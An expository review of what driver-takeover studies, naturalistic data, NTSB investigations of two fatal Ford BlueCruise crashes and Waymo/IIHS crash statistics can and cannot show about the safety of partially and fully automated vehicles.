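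Pipkorn thought the setting might explain the difference, but that timing was a more likely explanation. Her drivers got the request before they could see the hazard, while Gold and colleagues' drivers got it just as the accident came into view. Because the studies differed in both setting and timing, comparing them does not test the effect of using a simulator. Such a test would need the same event, with the same timing, in both settings.

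### Whether a better simulator helps

There is only weak evidence that results change when a simulator has higher fidelity, meaning that it reproduces the view, controls and motion of a real car more closely. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of fidelity on takeover time in their meta-analysis of 129 studies.

Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) appear to disagree in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. They collected 150 average takeover times from 36 papers and used clustering to sort them into four groups of similar experiments. The group with mostly low-fidelity simulators had the shortest takeover times and no crashes.

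| Main type of simulator | Averages in group | Non-driving task compulsory | Mean time budget | Mean takeover time | Mean crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fidelity (60%) | 15 | 13% | not available | 1.55 s | 0% |
| Medium fidelity (90%) | 31 | 26% | 8.8 s | 3.18 s | not available |
| High fidelity (89%) | 57 | 51% | 5.8 s | 2.64 s | 1.7% |
| High fidelity (60%) | 47 | 70% | 6.7 s | 2.54 s | 15.4% |

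These groups differ in much more than the simulator. Drivers in the low-fidelity group seldom had to do another task, so they were probably watching the road when the event occurred, which alone could explain why they were quick. The group also contains only 9 of the roughly 20 low-fidelity results in the data, and its crash rate of zero is based on four values.

The two high-fidelity groups had similar takeover times, but drivers in one crashed about nine times as often as drivers in the other, and more of them had a compulsory task. The drivers' activity therefore seems to matter more than the quality of the simulator. The clustering also took account of journal rankings, so the groups partly reflect where researchers published.

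The reviews are compatible, because Soares and colleagues did not isolate the effect of simulator fidelity. Even an expensive simulator gives a carmaker little reason to expect the same behaviour on the road if the drivers in it had nothing to do but wait for an event.

### Steering errors in real traffic

BMW developed a way to study drivers on public roads before a new system is ready. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues used a production car whose steering assistance requires hands on the wheel. They switched off the sensor that checks for hands and changed the display, so that the car seemed to have a hands-free system.

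A trained safety driver sat in the passenger seat with extra pedals, mirrors and switches. At a chosen spot, the safety driver could trigger a steering error that made the car drift towards the right shoulder. If the participant did nothing, the safety driver could brake or grab the wheel.

Twenty people drove the car on a motorway near Phoenix, Arizona. Eight used partial automation several times a month and 12 had never used it. Each experienced one drift with an urgent warning and, later, one without. All of them steered back, and the safety driver never had to act before the participant did. The 18 drivers with usable video reacted 0.42 to 1.44 seconds after the car began to move sideways. Drivers reacted faster with the warning. Practice should have helped them in the second drift, which had no warning, so the true benefit of the warning may be larger than the measured one.

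Twenty successes out of 20 would meet the usual rule for controllability. Witt and colleagues report that nobody swerved or lost control, but some participants reacted so strongly that the safety driver helped to stabilise the car afterwards. The test therefore cannot show that everyone would have managed alone.

The safety precautions also limit what the result shows. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and the shoulder was clear. These precautions were necessary on a public road, but they excluded inattentive drivers and blocked shoulders, the two conditions that would make a drift most dangerous. In a follow-up study that triggered drifts close to another object, drivers reacted significantly faster. This is the best evidence here that real danger makes people react faster, at least if they notice it.

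In interviews after the drive, 8 of the 18 drivers, including 7 of the 11 newcomers, said they believed that the system was responsible for driving. They had all reacted quickly anyway, so their reaction times did not show this misunderstanding. Witt and colleagues conclude that people respond instinctively to an immediate threat, whatever they believe about responsibility. This is plausible when a car lurches sideways, but it does not follow when a car carries on smoothly towards an obstacle, because drivers can see the danger and still expect the automation to deal with it.

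### Expecting an event

Hazards are rare on the road but common in experiments, and this can affect how often people notice them. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), a crash report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes two laboratory studies that show how large the effect can be. In the first, half of the filmed road scenes contained a hazard, and people could usually spot it in less than half a second of video. In the second, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when shown the scenes briefly.

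Unlike someone watching a short clip, a driver can look again, so the miss rate on the road should be lower. But most takeover experiments resemble the first study more than the second, including the experiment by Louw and colleagues in which drivers caught every failure.

Researchers can reduce the problem by staging a single event after a long uneventful drive and giving participants a cover story, as Wiggerich did. They should also analyse the first event separately, since people take over faster the second time. Participants will still be less unsuspecting than owners, because they have signed a consent form, know that the car is being studied, and often have an experimenter sitting beside them. A high failure rate is therefore more convincing than a low one.

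### Months of habit

Critics often object that experimental drives are too short. Pipkorn found no difference between short and longer periods of automation, but her longer period was under 15 minutes, so the result does not show whether long journeys would differ.

However, the main difference may be the driver's experience with the automation rather than the length of the journey. The two fatal crashes in the NTSB report happened in the 26th and 16th minutes after the drivers had started their cars. A laboratory drive can easily last that long, but it cannot reproduce the months in which an owner learns that the automation nearly always works.

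Field studies suggest that drivers use this experience to do other things. NTSB cites several, the most recent from 2025:

- In one naturalistic study, drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. At 65 mph, that is about once every three minutes.
- Reagan and colleagues compared two generations of systems from the same carmaker. Drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption.
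- In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, owners of cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while using partial automation. They also thought it safer to do so then than in manual driving. Between 12% and 52%, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.
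- Research from 2019 and 2021 found that drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with partial automation than without it.

Most of these compare driving with and without automation. Their shared weakness is that drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and may do so on quiet roads where they would look away more anyway. Following the same people over time gives better evidence of adaptation. In a four-week trial that IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2021, drivers with a lane-centring system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The trial was small, but the change is in the direction Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict.

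Drivers who hear a hands-off warning every few miles will learn how long they can safely ignore it and how little they need to move the wheel to silence it. A laboratory volunteer hearing it for the first time is more likely to treat it as a sign of danger, so an experiment on newcomers could make a warning look more effective than it will be after a month of use.

Experienced users may understand their duties better than newcomers but perform them less carefully. In the BMW study, only one of the seven experienced users interviewed thought the system was responsible for driving. Researchers who recruit only one of these groups will miss how the other understands and performs its duties.

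### Volunteers

Many simulator studies recruit people who are easy to reach. Soares and colleagues found that average age and the balance of men and women varied little between their four groups of experiments. They attribute this to small samples drawn from university students or from staff at research centres and carmakers. These participants may be unusually familiar with technology, and they have agreed to follow instructions.

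Study participants are also sober and rested. According to NTSB, about 30% to 32% of American road deaths from 2020 to 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment. Researchers have good reasons to exclude drunk participants, and a comparison of two displays may still hold on the road. The percentage of participants who cope will not, because the sample leaves out some of the drivers least able to cope.

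### What 16,446 real takeovers add

Drivers in a naturalistic study have no staged event to expect. Wang and Zhou's collection of takeovers, ADAS-TO, combines drives that the team recorded around Tampa, Florida, with drives contributed by users of openpilot, an add-on software system. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was in control and the openpilot equipment only recorded, so the data cover much more than openpilot.

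Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centred on the moment the automation switched off. Drivers usually began to brake or steer before that moment, but typically by only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake is a common way to switch the system off. The order of events is therefore little evidence of alertness, but it does mean that researchers who measure from the moment of disengagement will often start measuring too late.

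More importantly, the time to collision often fell further after the automation switched off. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead at that moment. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the following five seconds than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

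This does not mean that drivers made things worse. If the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c*, and the driver is slowing relative to the vehicle ahead at a rate *b*, the time to collision changes at a rate of

−1 + *sb*/*c*²

Without braking, the time to collision (the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*) falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the relative deceleration *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. For a car 30 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s, that threshold is 0.8 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it is 3.3 m/s², and the driver needs time to build up that much braking. Until then, the time to collision keeps falling, even if the driver is responding correctly.

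The 78.5% figure also applies only to cars that were still closing. Among all 3,827 takeovers with usable measurements before and after, the share was 62.5%. The recordings cannot show what would have happened if the driver had left the automation on.

Most of these takeovers were far from emergencies. The median of the minimum time to collision fell from 12.8 seconds before the switch to 8.7 seconds after it. Experiments that start with an obstacle 5 or 7 seconds away recreate rare, dangerous situations. That is sensible for a safety test, but the results should not be generalised to ordinary takeovers. Such situations do occur on the road. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the most extreme cases, and 323 of them involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

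The field data give some support to the laboratory account of why drivers brake. Wang and Zhou fitted a model in which braking is proportional to looming, the apparent growth of the vehicle ahead. The model predicted the gap over the next five seconds with a typical error of 1.34 m for drivers it had not been fitted to. Another standard model did almost exactly as well, so the fit does not prove that drivers respond to looming. The clips show the road but not the driver, so researchers cannot tell from them whether a driver who responded late was inattentive or waiting for the car to act.

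Experimenters should keep recording after the driver's first input, because when drivers brake, the margin tends to be smallest about a second later.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways, provided they keep watching the road. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise was travelling at about 75 mph through San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda that had stopped in its lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

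The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. Five seconds before impact, a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react could still have stopped by braking at 4.8 m/s², well within what a car can do on a dry road.

The Ford's own camera recorded where the driver was looking in those five seconds. His gaze alternated between the central screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds), so he looked at the road for one second in total. Another passage of the NTSB report gives this total as at most 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of the longest single glance. The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. About two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, but accepted that he might have glanced at the screen, which was showing directions to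 a charging station.

The rating followed from how the system worked. It issued an alert when a driver looked away for 5 continuous seconds, then escalated through further alerts to braking. Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds restarted the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, look ahead for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road 4% of the time. The San Antonio driver did get alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

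Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. Two people died. The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a single image from its camera, taken two seconds before impact, showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

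NTSB investigators put a person in the same position in another Mach-E. Whenever this person looked straight at a phone held there, the system classified them as looking through the windscreen. The investigators also estimated that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and she had cannabis compounds in her blood. The system was not designed to detect alcohol or cannabis.

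Stricter monitoring was already possible. Euro NCAP requires more of cars that seek its top ratings:

| Behaviour | Ford's system in these cars | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
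| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

A system that met these requirements might have warned the San Antonio driver again, although a warning in the last second or two would have come too late. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such standard, but the NTSB recommended one that covers both repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight.

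Ford had designed the cars' cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving, because false alarms could cause sudden braking in traffic. This limit was not in the owner's manual. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, did not respond in either crash. On 31 March 2026, the NTSB announced its conclusion that the drivers' overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes (NTSB, 2026).

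### What a standard study would have missed

The San Antonio driver never touched the controls, so he would have had no takeover time to include in an average. A questionnaire, or a study that measured attention with the car's own monitoring system, would have recorded him as attentive. A researcher would have had to examine his individual glances to find the problem.

The driver would probably not have behaved this way in a study. He had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and needed to find a charging station. In an experiment, researchers would have told him to watch the road or given him a set task, and he would not have had to worry about the battery.

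Simulator research had found part of the danger, though. NTSB cites a 2007 paper by Horrey and Wickens in which people driving manually looked at a display inside the car, and a hazard sometimes appeared when they looked back at the road. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After glances under 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds to respond and did not crash. Knowing that longer glances are more dangerous is useful for designing a monitoring system, even if the exact times differ on the road. The experiment could not show how often owners of a hands-free car would take several long glances in a row.

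The Philadelphia crash was further from what researchers usually stage. It involved alcohol, probable phone use, a speed 27 mph over the limit and a work zone in the early hours. BMW's researchers would not have let an impaired participant drive. The speed also mattered, because at 45 mph the stopped car would have been visible for about 8 seconds instead of 5.

Some of the faults could be found without a sample of drivers. One person with a phone was enough to show that the camera could be fooled, and anyone reading the design documents could have worked out that a glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the timer. A carmaker can look for such faults before it recruits volunteers.

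Crash investigations start with a crash, so they cannot show how many owners glance at the navigation screen in the same way and arrive safely. They also depend on what the car recorded. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored what the Ford's sensors detected saved nothing about the crash. NTSB interviewed neither of the Ford drivers. Investigators also cannot separate the effects of alcohol, phone use and speed in a single crash. A simulator study could vary them one at a time because nobody in it is in danger.

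## From driver studies to the safety of AI-driven vehicles

Suppose a driver study avoids all these problems. The participants behave as owners would, the car fails to react to an obstacle, and all 20 drivers avoid it. The carmaker may then conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least 85% of owners would cope with that obstacle. To conclude that the vehicle is safe, the carmaker needs five more premises:

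1. The failures staged in the study represent those that will occur on the road.
2. The carmaker knows how often they will occur.
3. The system in the study is the one customers will use.
4. A small sample can show that a small risk is small.
5. A driver is there to act.

These five premises are fairly easy to defend for a steering fault in an ordinary car. Engineers can describe the fault, estimate its rate from the parts involved, and reproduce it in a car that will stay much the same for years. The premises are harder to defend for automation, especially for a learned driving system, whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning instead of written rules.

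### Failures that nobody has staged

An experimenter can only stage a failure that somebody has thought of. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies an early version of ISO 21448 to a generic Level 3 motorway system. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. A driver study can cover the known unsafe situations, but not the unsafe ones that engineers haven't yet discovered.

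*Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) describes how engineers look for the remaining hazards. They draw on experience, field data and lessons from earlier systems, then reason through what might go wrong. This worked fairly well when they could consider one system in isolation and list its faults. With automation, the danger also depends on the road, the weather, other traffic and what the driver is doing, and there are too many combinations to list.

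Engineers can read written rules and design tests around them. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignored vehicles it had never detected moving, and anyone who knew that rule could have tested it by approaching a stationary car at 70 mph. A learned system may have a similar blind spot that is not written down anywhere, because it came from the training examples. Engineers may find it only by testing the right combination of conditions, or after a crash.

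A study that leaves out a rare kind of failure can greatly underestimate how often drivers will be unable to cope. Suppose 90% of the failures on the road resemble the one in the study, and 1% of drivers fail to handle them. The other 10% are of a kind the study didn't include, and 30% of drivers fail to handle those. The overall share is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, almost four times the 1% found in the study.

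### How often the car needs its driver

Even a perfect figure for the share of drivers who fail says little about safety until it is combined with the frequency of the event:

crash rate = rate of events that need the driver × share of drivers who fail

Suppose a partially automated car would crash once every 10,000 miles if its driver did nothing. After 20 successes out of 20, the largest failure share that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

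1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

The car could therefore crash as often as 0.139 times per 10,000 miles, or once every 72,000 miles. It might also never crash, since the study gives only an upper limit.

American drivers do much better than that limit. About 10.9 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes in 2024, according to figures from the road safety regulator NHTSA, reproduced by the US National Safety Council (NSC). Dividing the number of deaths by the death rate in NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives about 3.3 trillion miles driven that year. The average vehicle was therefore in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. A design that passed the 20-driver test could crash more than four times as often, even before counting crashes unrelated to takeovers.

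This comparison has to count vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two drivers. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, gives national rates for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A carmaker that counts each of its own cars in a crash must compare its rate with the crashed-vehicle rate, or its cars will look worse than they are.

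To show that takeover failures cause at most one crash per million miles, the carmaker in the example would have to show that no more than 1% of drivers fail. That takes 299 drivers without a single failure. The number depends heavily on how often the car needs help:

| Car needs its driver once every | Share of drivers who may fail | Drivers needed, all of whom must cope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 0.1% | 2,995 |
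| 10,000 miles | 1% | 299 |
| 100,000 miles | 10% | 29 |

One crash per million miles may still be too many if the crashes are severe. In 2024, about 1 in 170 police-reported crashes was fatal, but driving into a stationary car at motorway speed is much deadlier than the average crash. If 1 in 10 such collisions killed someone, the car would have a fatal crash every 10 million miles. By the same NHTSA figures, the average vehicle was in a fatal crash about once every 59 million miles in 2024, so the car's rate would be about six times as high. Showing that the car matches the national rate would take a study of about 1,800 drivers with no failures. The standard is also rising, because deaths fell from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), and to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road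 Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

Carmakers rarely know the event rate well enough to use the table. Counting every takeover greatly overestimates it, because most drivers who take over are just turning onto another road or stopping for a light. The rate is far too low if they count only crashes, because drivers prevent most of the crashes that would otherwise happen. Carmakers need to know how many crashes would have happened if the driver had not acted. They can only estimate this by simulating what the automation would have done next, and any error in the estimate causes a proportional error in the crash rate.

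### Rarer failures and less prepared drivers

Drivers probably handle rare failures worse than common ones. People miss more hazards when hazards are rare, drivers disengage more after a month with the same system, and Bainbridge expected this of anyone who monitors a reliable machine. If so, the table does not show that a carmaker needs fewer test drivers as its automation improves, although it seems to.

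Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once every 1,000 miles, and 1% of drivers fail to prevent a crash when it does. The car would have 10 crashes per million miles. Engineers then improve it so that it needs its driver only once every 10,000 miles. If the share of drivers who fail stayed at 1%, the car would have one crash per million miles. If the share rose to 5% because drivers had stopped expecting trouble, it would have five. At 10%, it would have 10, the same as before the improvement.

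More generally, let *r* be the event rate, and suppose the share of drivers who fail is proportional to *r*⁻ᵃ. The crash rate is then proportional to

*r* × *r*⁻ᵃ = *r*¹⁻ᵃ

If *a* is 0, drivers are equally ready however rare failures are, and crashes fall as fast as failures do. If *a* is 1, crashes do not fall. In the example where the share rises from 1% to 5%, *a* is about 0.7. To estimate *a*, researchers would have to give similar drivers cars that fail at different rates and follow them for months. A single session is not enough, because every participant experiences a failure within the hour.

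Events may also occur when drivers are least able to handle them. Monkhouse gives the example of lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back when it strays. A driver who needs this help has probably stopped paying attention, so if the system fails at that moment, the driver is less able than usual to take over. In such cases, multiplying the average event rate by the share of alert volunteers who fail would understate the risk.

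How often drivers fail to take over matters less when the car rarely needs them. If a car needs its driver only once in a million miles, these failures cannot cause more than one crash per million miles, even if every driver is asleep. Evidence that the car really is that reliable then matters much more than evidence about drivers.

### Software that changes after the study

A carmaker can update the driving software in its customers' cars overnight, whereas a brake pedal works much the same way throughout a car's life. One update can change how often the car fails, how it fails and what drivers expect of it.

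When software is written as rules, engineers can see which rules have changed and repeat the tests those rules affect. This is harder with a learned system, because retraining it to correct one behaviour can unintentionally change others. The whole driver study may then have to be repeated with new participants.

Results from driver studies can become outdated quickly. The German test of Autopilot used software from 2021, so it does not show how drivers would respond to Tesla's FSD Supervised, whose driving behaviour is largely learned. The newer system may miss fewer obstacles, and drivers may trust it more.

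Even an update aimed at a known fault may not fix it. Waymo updated the software in its driverless taxis to stop them from driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, but in November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations. Waymo recalled the software over the problem the next month. In a supervised car, the driver could correct such a mistake, but an owner who had heard about the update might be less ready to step in.

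### When no driver is there to act

Monkhouse traces the idea of controllability in car safety to European research projects of the early 1990s, when it was reasonable to assume that the driver was always in control and aware of the surroundings. Engineers could then design for faults that the driver would correct. For example, they might let a faulty engine accelerate the car by up to 1.5 m/s² more than the driver requested, for at most a second, because a driver can handle that by braking. If a part fails, the usual remedy is to switch off the affected function and let the driver continue without it.

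Switching off the automation in a driverless taxi would leave nobody driving, so the car has to keep steering and braking well enough to reach a safe place, even with a damaged sensor or a failed computer. Engineers also cannot justify a lower risk class by assuming that a driver would cope, so dangerous faults have to be rarer than in a car with a capable driver.

People still affect the safety of driverless cars, but researchers have to study them in other roles:

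- **Remote helpers.** A Waymo car can ask a person at a distant screen to help it interpret an unusual situation. Researchers can measure how long the helper takes to understand the scene and how often the advice is wrong. The helper joins without having seen what led up to it, much like a driver who has just looked up from a phone.
- **Passengers.** They may leave their seat belts off, open a door into traffic or fail to find the button that stops the car.
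- **Other road users.** Pedestrians and drivers have to predict what a driverless car will do, and they may misjudge when it will brake or give way.

Waymo's crash record suggests that other drivers deserve particular attention. Nearly half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions. It has 48% fewer of these than the human benchmark, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Yet driverless cars rear-end other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do, according to Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The most likely explanation is that other drivers cause most of the remaining rear-end collisions by running into the back of the taxi. An experiment could test whether they do so because the taxi brakes unexpectedly.

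### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Without a driver to test, researchers can compare how often driverless and human-driven vehicles crash. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The company compares these miles with human driving on ordinary streets in the same areas, leaving out motorways:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
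|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. That reduction is far too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. A true average of 1 or 8 crashes could easily produce a count of 3, so the real reduction might be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

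These are the company's own calculations, but it publishes the underlying data, and an independent study found a difference in the same direction. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined driverless cars up to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the main difficulty, which was that companies must report minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. After removing duplicates and incidents that did not count, the researchers had 736 crashes involving several companies. They read each report and kept the 159 crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

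TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles that a reasonable person would report, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Deciding which crashes meet that standard is subjective, but this is unlikely to account for the whole difference. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 203 such crashes, so the researchers would have had to misjudge another 139 as too minor to report.

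The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's estimated advantage in each city therefore depends largely on the benchmark. The benchmark includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

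Such choices can matter a great deal. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both could be right. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are police-reportable may explain the smaller figure.

Waymo does not publish a comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles. At the national rate for 2024, vehicles covering 271 million miles would be involved in four or five fatal crashes. If a driverless fleet had half that rate, the difference would have only about a 10% chance of being statistically significant over that distance. Waymo has instead reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in their place. The software avoided every crash when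 it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is largely to be expected from software that does not speed or drive drunk, so the second is a better test of its skill in an emergency.

**Software versions.** Waymo's figures combine every software version it has used without a driver, because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. A recent version could therefore be worse than average without this being visible in the total. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, a standard statistical test would detect the change about two times in three after 10 million miles, which the fleet covers within weeks. Crashes with serious injuries are so rare that the same test would need hundreds of millions of miles to detect a doubling. Waymo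 therefore has to judge each new version before release, using simulations and other tests, and explain its reasons in its safety case.

### The average driver and the careful driver

Being safer than the average driver is a modest achievement, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The title of the Streetsblog article calls the human standard "way too low". By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state road safety offices, objects in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have demanded perfection from driverless cars while accepting a terrible human record. Both views can be right, because a car that is safer than the average driver would reduce crashes if it replaced average drivers, but a sober passenger who gives up driving to ride in it may want it to be safer than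 an attentive driver.

Waymo uses a reference model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Engineers can put the model and the automation through the same simulated emergencies and see which avoids more crashes or crashes less severely. Simulation avoids the main weakness of the crash record, which is having to wait for real emergencies.

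The result depends on how quickly the reference driver reacts and how well it brakes and steers. Driver studies can supply those values, so they remain useful even for a car without a driver. But a reference driver that reacts half a second too slowly would make every automated car look better by comparison. No one can derive a crash rate from the model either, because there is no record of how many miles real people drive in that ideal state.

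### Using a computer to extend a small study

Computer models of drivers are one way to deal with small samples. Researchers fit a model to data from a few dozen people, then run it through thousands of failures that would take years to stage with real drivers. Mole and colleagues did this with steering failures.

A newer model, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, simulates the first seconds after a driver takes over. The simulated driver learns by trial and error to drive safely, but with three human limitations. It misjudges distances, it responds strongly to objects that loom quickly, and its hands and feet act after a delay. The typical error in judging a distance *d* is

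σ = √(σ₀² + (*kd*)²), up to a fixed maximum

where σ₀ is the error at very short range and *k* sets how fast it grows. With illustrative values of 1 m for σ₀ and 0.07 for *k*, the error is 1.2 m for a car 10 m away and 4.3 m for one 60 m away. A driver who has just looked up may therefore brake too gently because the obstacle seems further off than it is.

The model also adapts to the individual driver. As the person steers and brakes, the program compares these inputs with what many versions of the simulated driver would do and favours the versions that match. In a test with 41 people, the adaptive model detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than models that did not adapt. Its estimates of the drivers' limitations also varied with their eye movements, which suggests that the estimates reflect something real about attention.

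Sun and colleagues designed the model to tell a car when its driver needs help, and it is better suited to that than to estimating crash rates. Simulating a million takeovers gives a very precise failure rate for the model but does not correct any error in the model itself. If none of the 41 people behaved like the slowest 1% of owners, their data would not show how those owners behave. The model also starts when the driver takes over, so it leaves out people who watch the obstacle and never act.

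### Looking for misuse and monitoring the fleet

Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, show how to test for the misuse that engineers are meant to foresee under ISO 21448. Their scenario is an automated overtaking manoeuvre on a motorway with missing lane markings. They ask what happens if the driver misreads the situation and takes over late, or takes over in time but steers too little. A simulator then presents the scenario, with a sound and a message to prompt the driver to take over.

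Patel and colleagues demonstrated the method but did not evaluate whether it prevents misuse. The method is clearly useful for checking whether a car can withstand a mistake that engineers have already imagined. Discovering new kinds of misuse is harder, because volunteers rarely misuse a car while somebody is watching. An experimenter can tell volunteers to respond late, but this does not show how many owners would respond late on their own.

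Monitoring cars after they go on sale captures misuse and failures that nobody anticipated. It also produces far more data than experiments do. If 100,000 owners each use the automation for 1,000 miles a month, and the driver needs to take over once every 10,000 miles, the carmaker can observe 10,000 such events a month. That is more than twice the number of participants in the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled.

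The drawback of monitoring is that some of the data come from crashes. At one crash per million miles, this fleet would have 100 crashes in the first month. A carmaker that relies on monitoring should therefore look for earlier signs, such as late braking or repeated attention warnings, and be ready to restrict the system when they increase. Driver studies can help establish which signs precede a crash.

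Outsiders can do much less because they lack mileage data. American rules require companies to report crashes of automated cars but not how far the cars have driven. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. For two other driverless car companies, Cruise and Zoox, IIHS researchers counted 50 and 10 reportable crashes but could not tell whether these numbers were high or low for the distance driven. IIHS concluded that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

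### Three views of what should count as evidence

The argument that driver studies are necessary is strongest for partial automation. These cars depend on the driver by design, so a carmaker that has never tested ordinary drivers has not tested the whole system. Studies can also reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The German test of Autopilot found one with only 39 people, whereas a crash database would have needed many collisions to reveal as much. These are good reasons to use studies to find bad designs, but 20 successes in a study still do not show that the crash rate is low.

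Those who trust only outcome data reply that the goal is to prevent crashes. Crash records reflect the effects of drunk drivers, unforeseen failures and every software update, and researchers who use them don't have to estimate how often the car needs help. Researchers have long judged safety features such as electronic stability control this way. The approach works well for a driverless fleet that publishes its mileage. It works less well for partial automation, which will have a low crash rate if drivers use it mostly on motorways in good weather, even if it makes those drives more dangerous. Crash data also can't show how safe a new car is until its first owners have taken the risk of driving it.

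A third group would stop relying on the driver. IIHS points out that supervising automation can wear down a driver's attention and that many people trust partial automation too much. Better warnings may help, but drivers would still have to supervise the automation, which people do badly. Another argument for this approach is that a car that almost never needs its driver is safe even if the driver is inattentive.

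That standard is hard to reach. Monkhouse cites an old warning that removing the operator does not remove human error, because designers make mistakes too. Waymo's results come from city streets in places with little snow, and they do not show that a car sold to the public could drive itself everywhere. They also do not isolate the effect of removing the driver, because Waymo's cars differ from ordinary ones in their sensors, their software and where they are allowed to go. A direct test would compare the same cars with and without a person supervising them. The IIHS study includes 25 reportable crashes of supervised Waymo cars, but not the matching mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.
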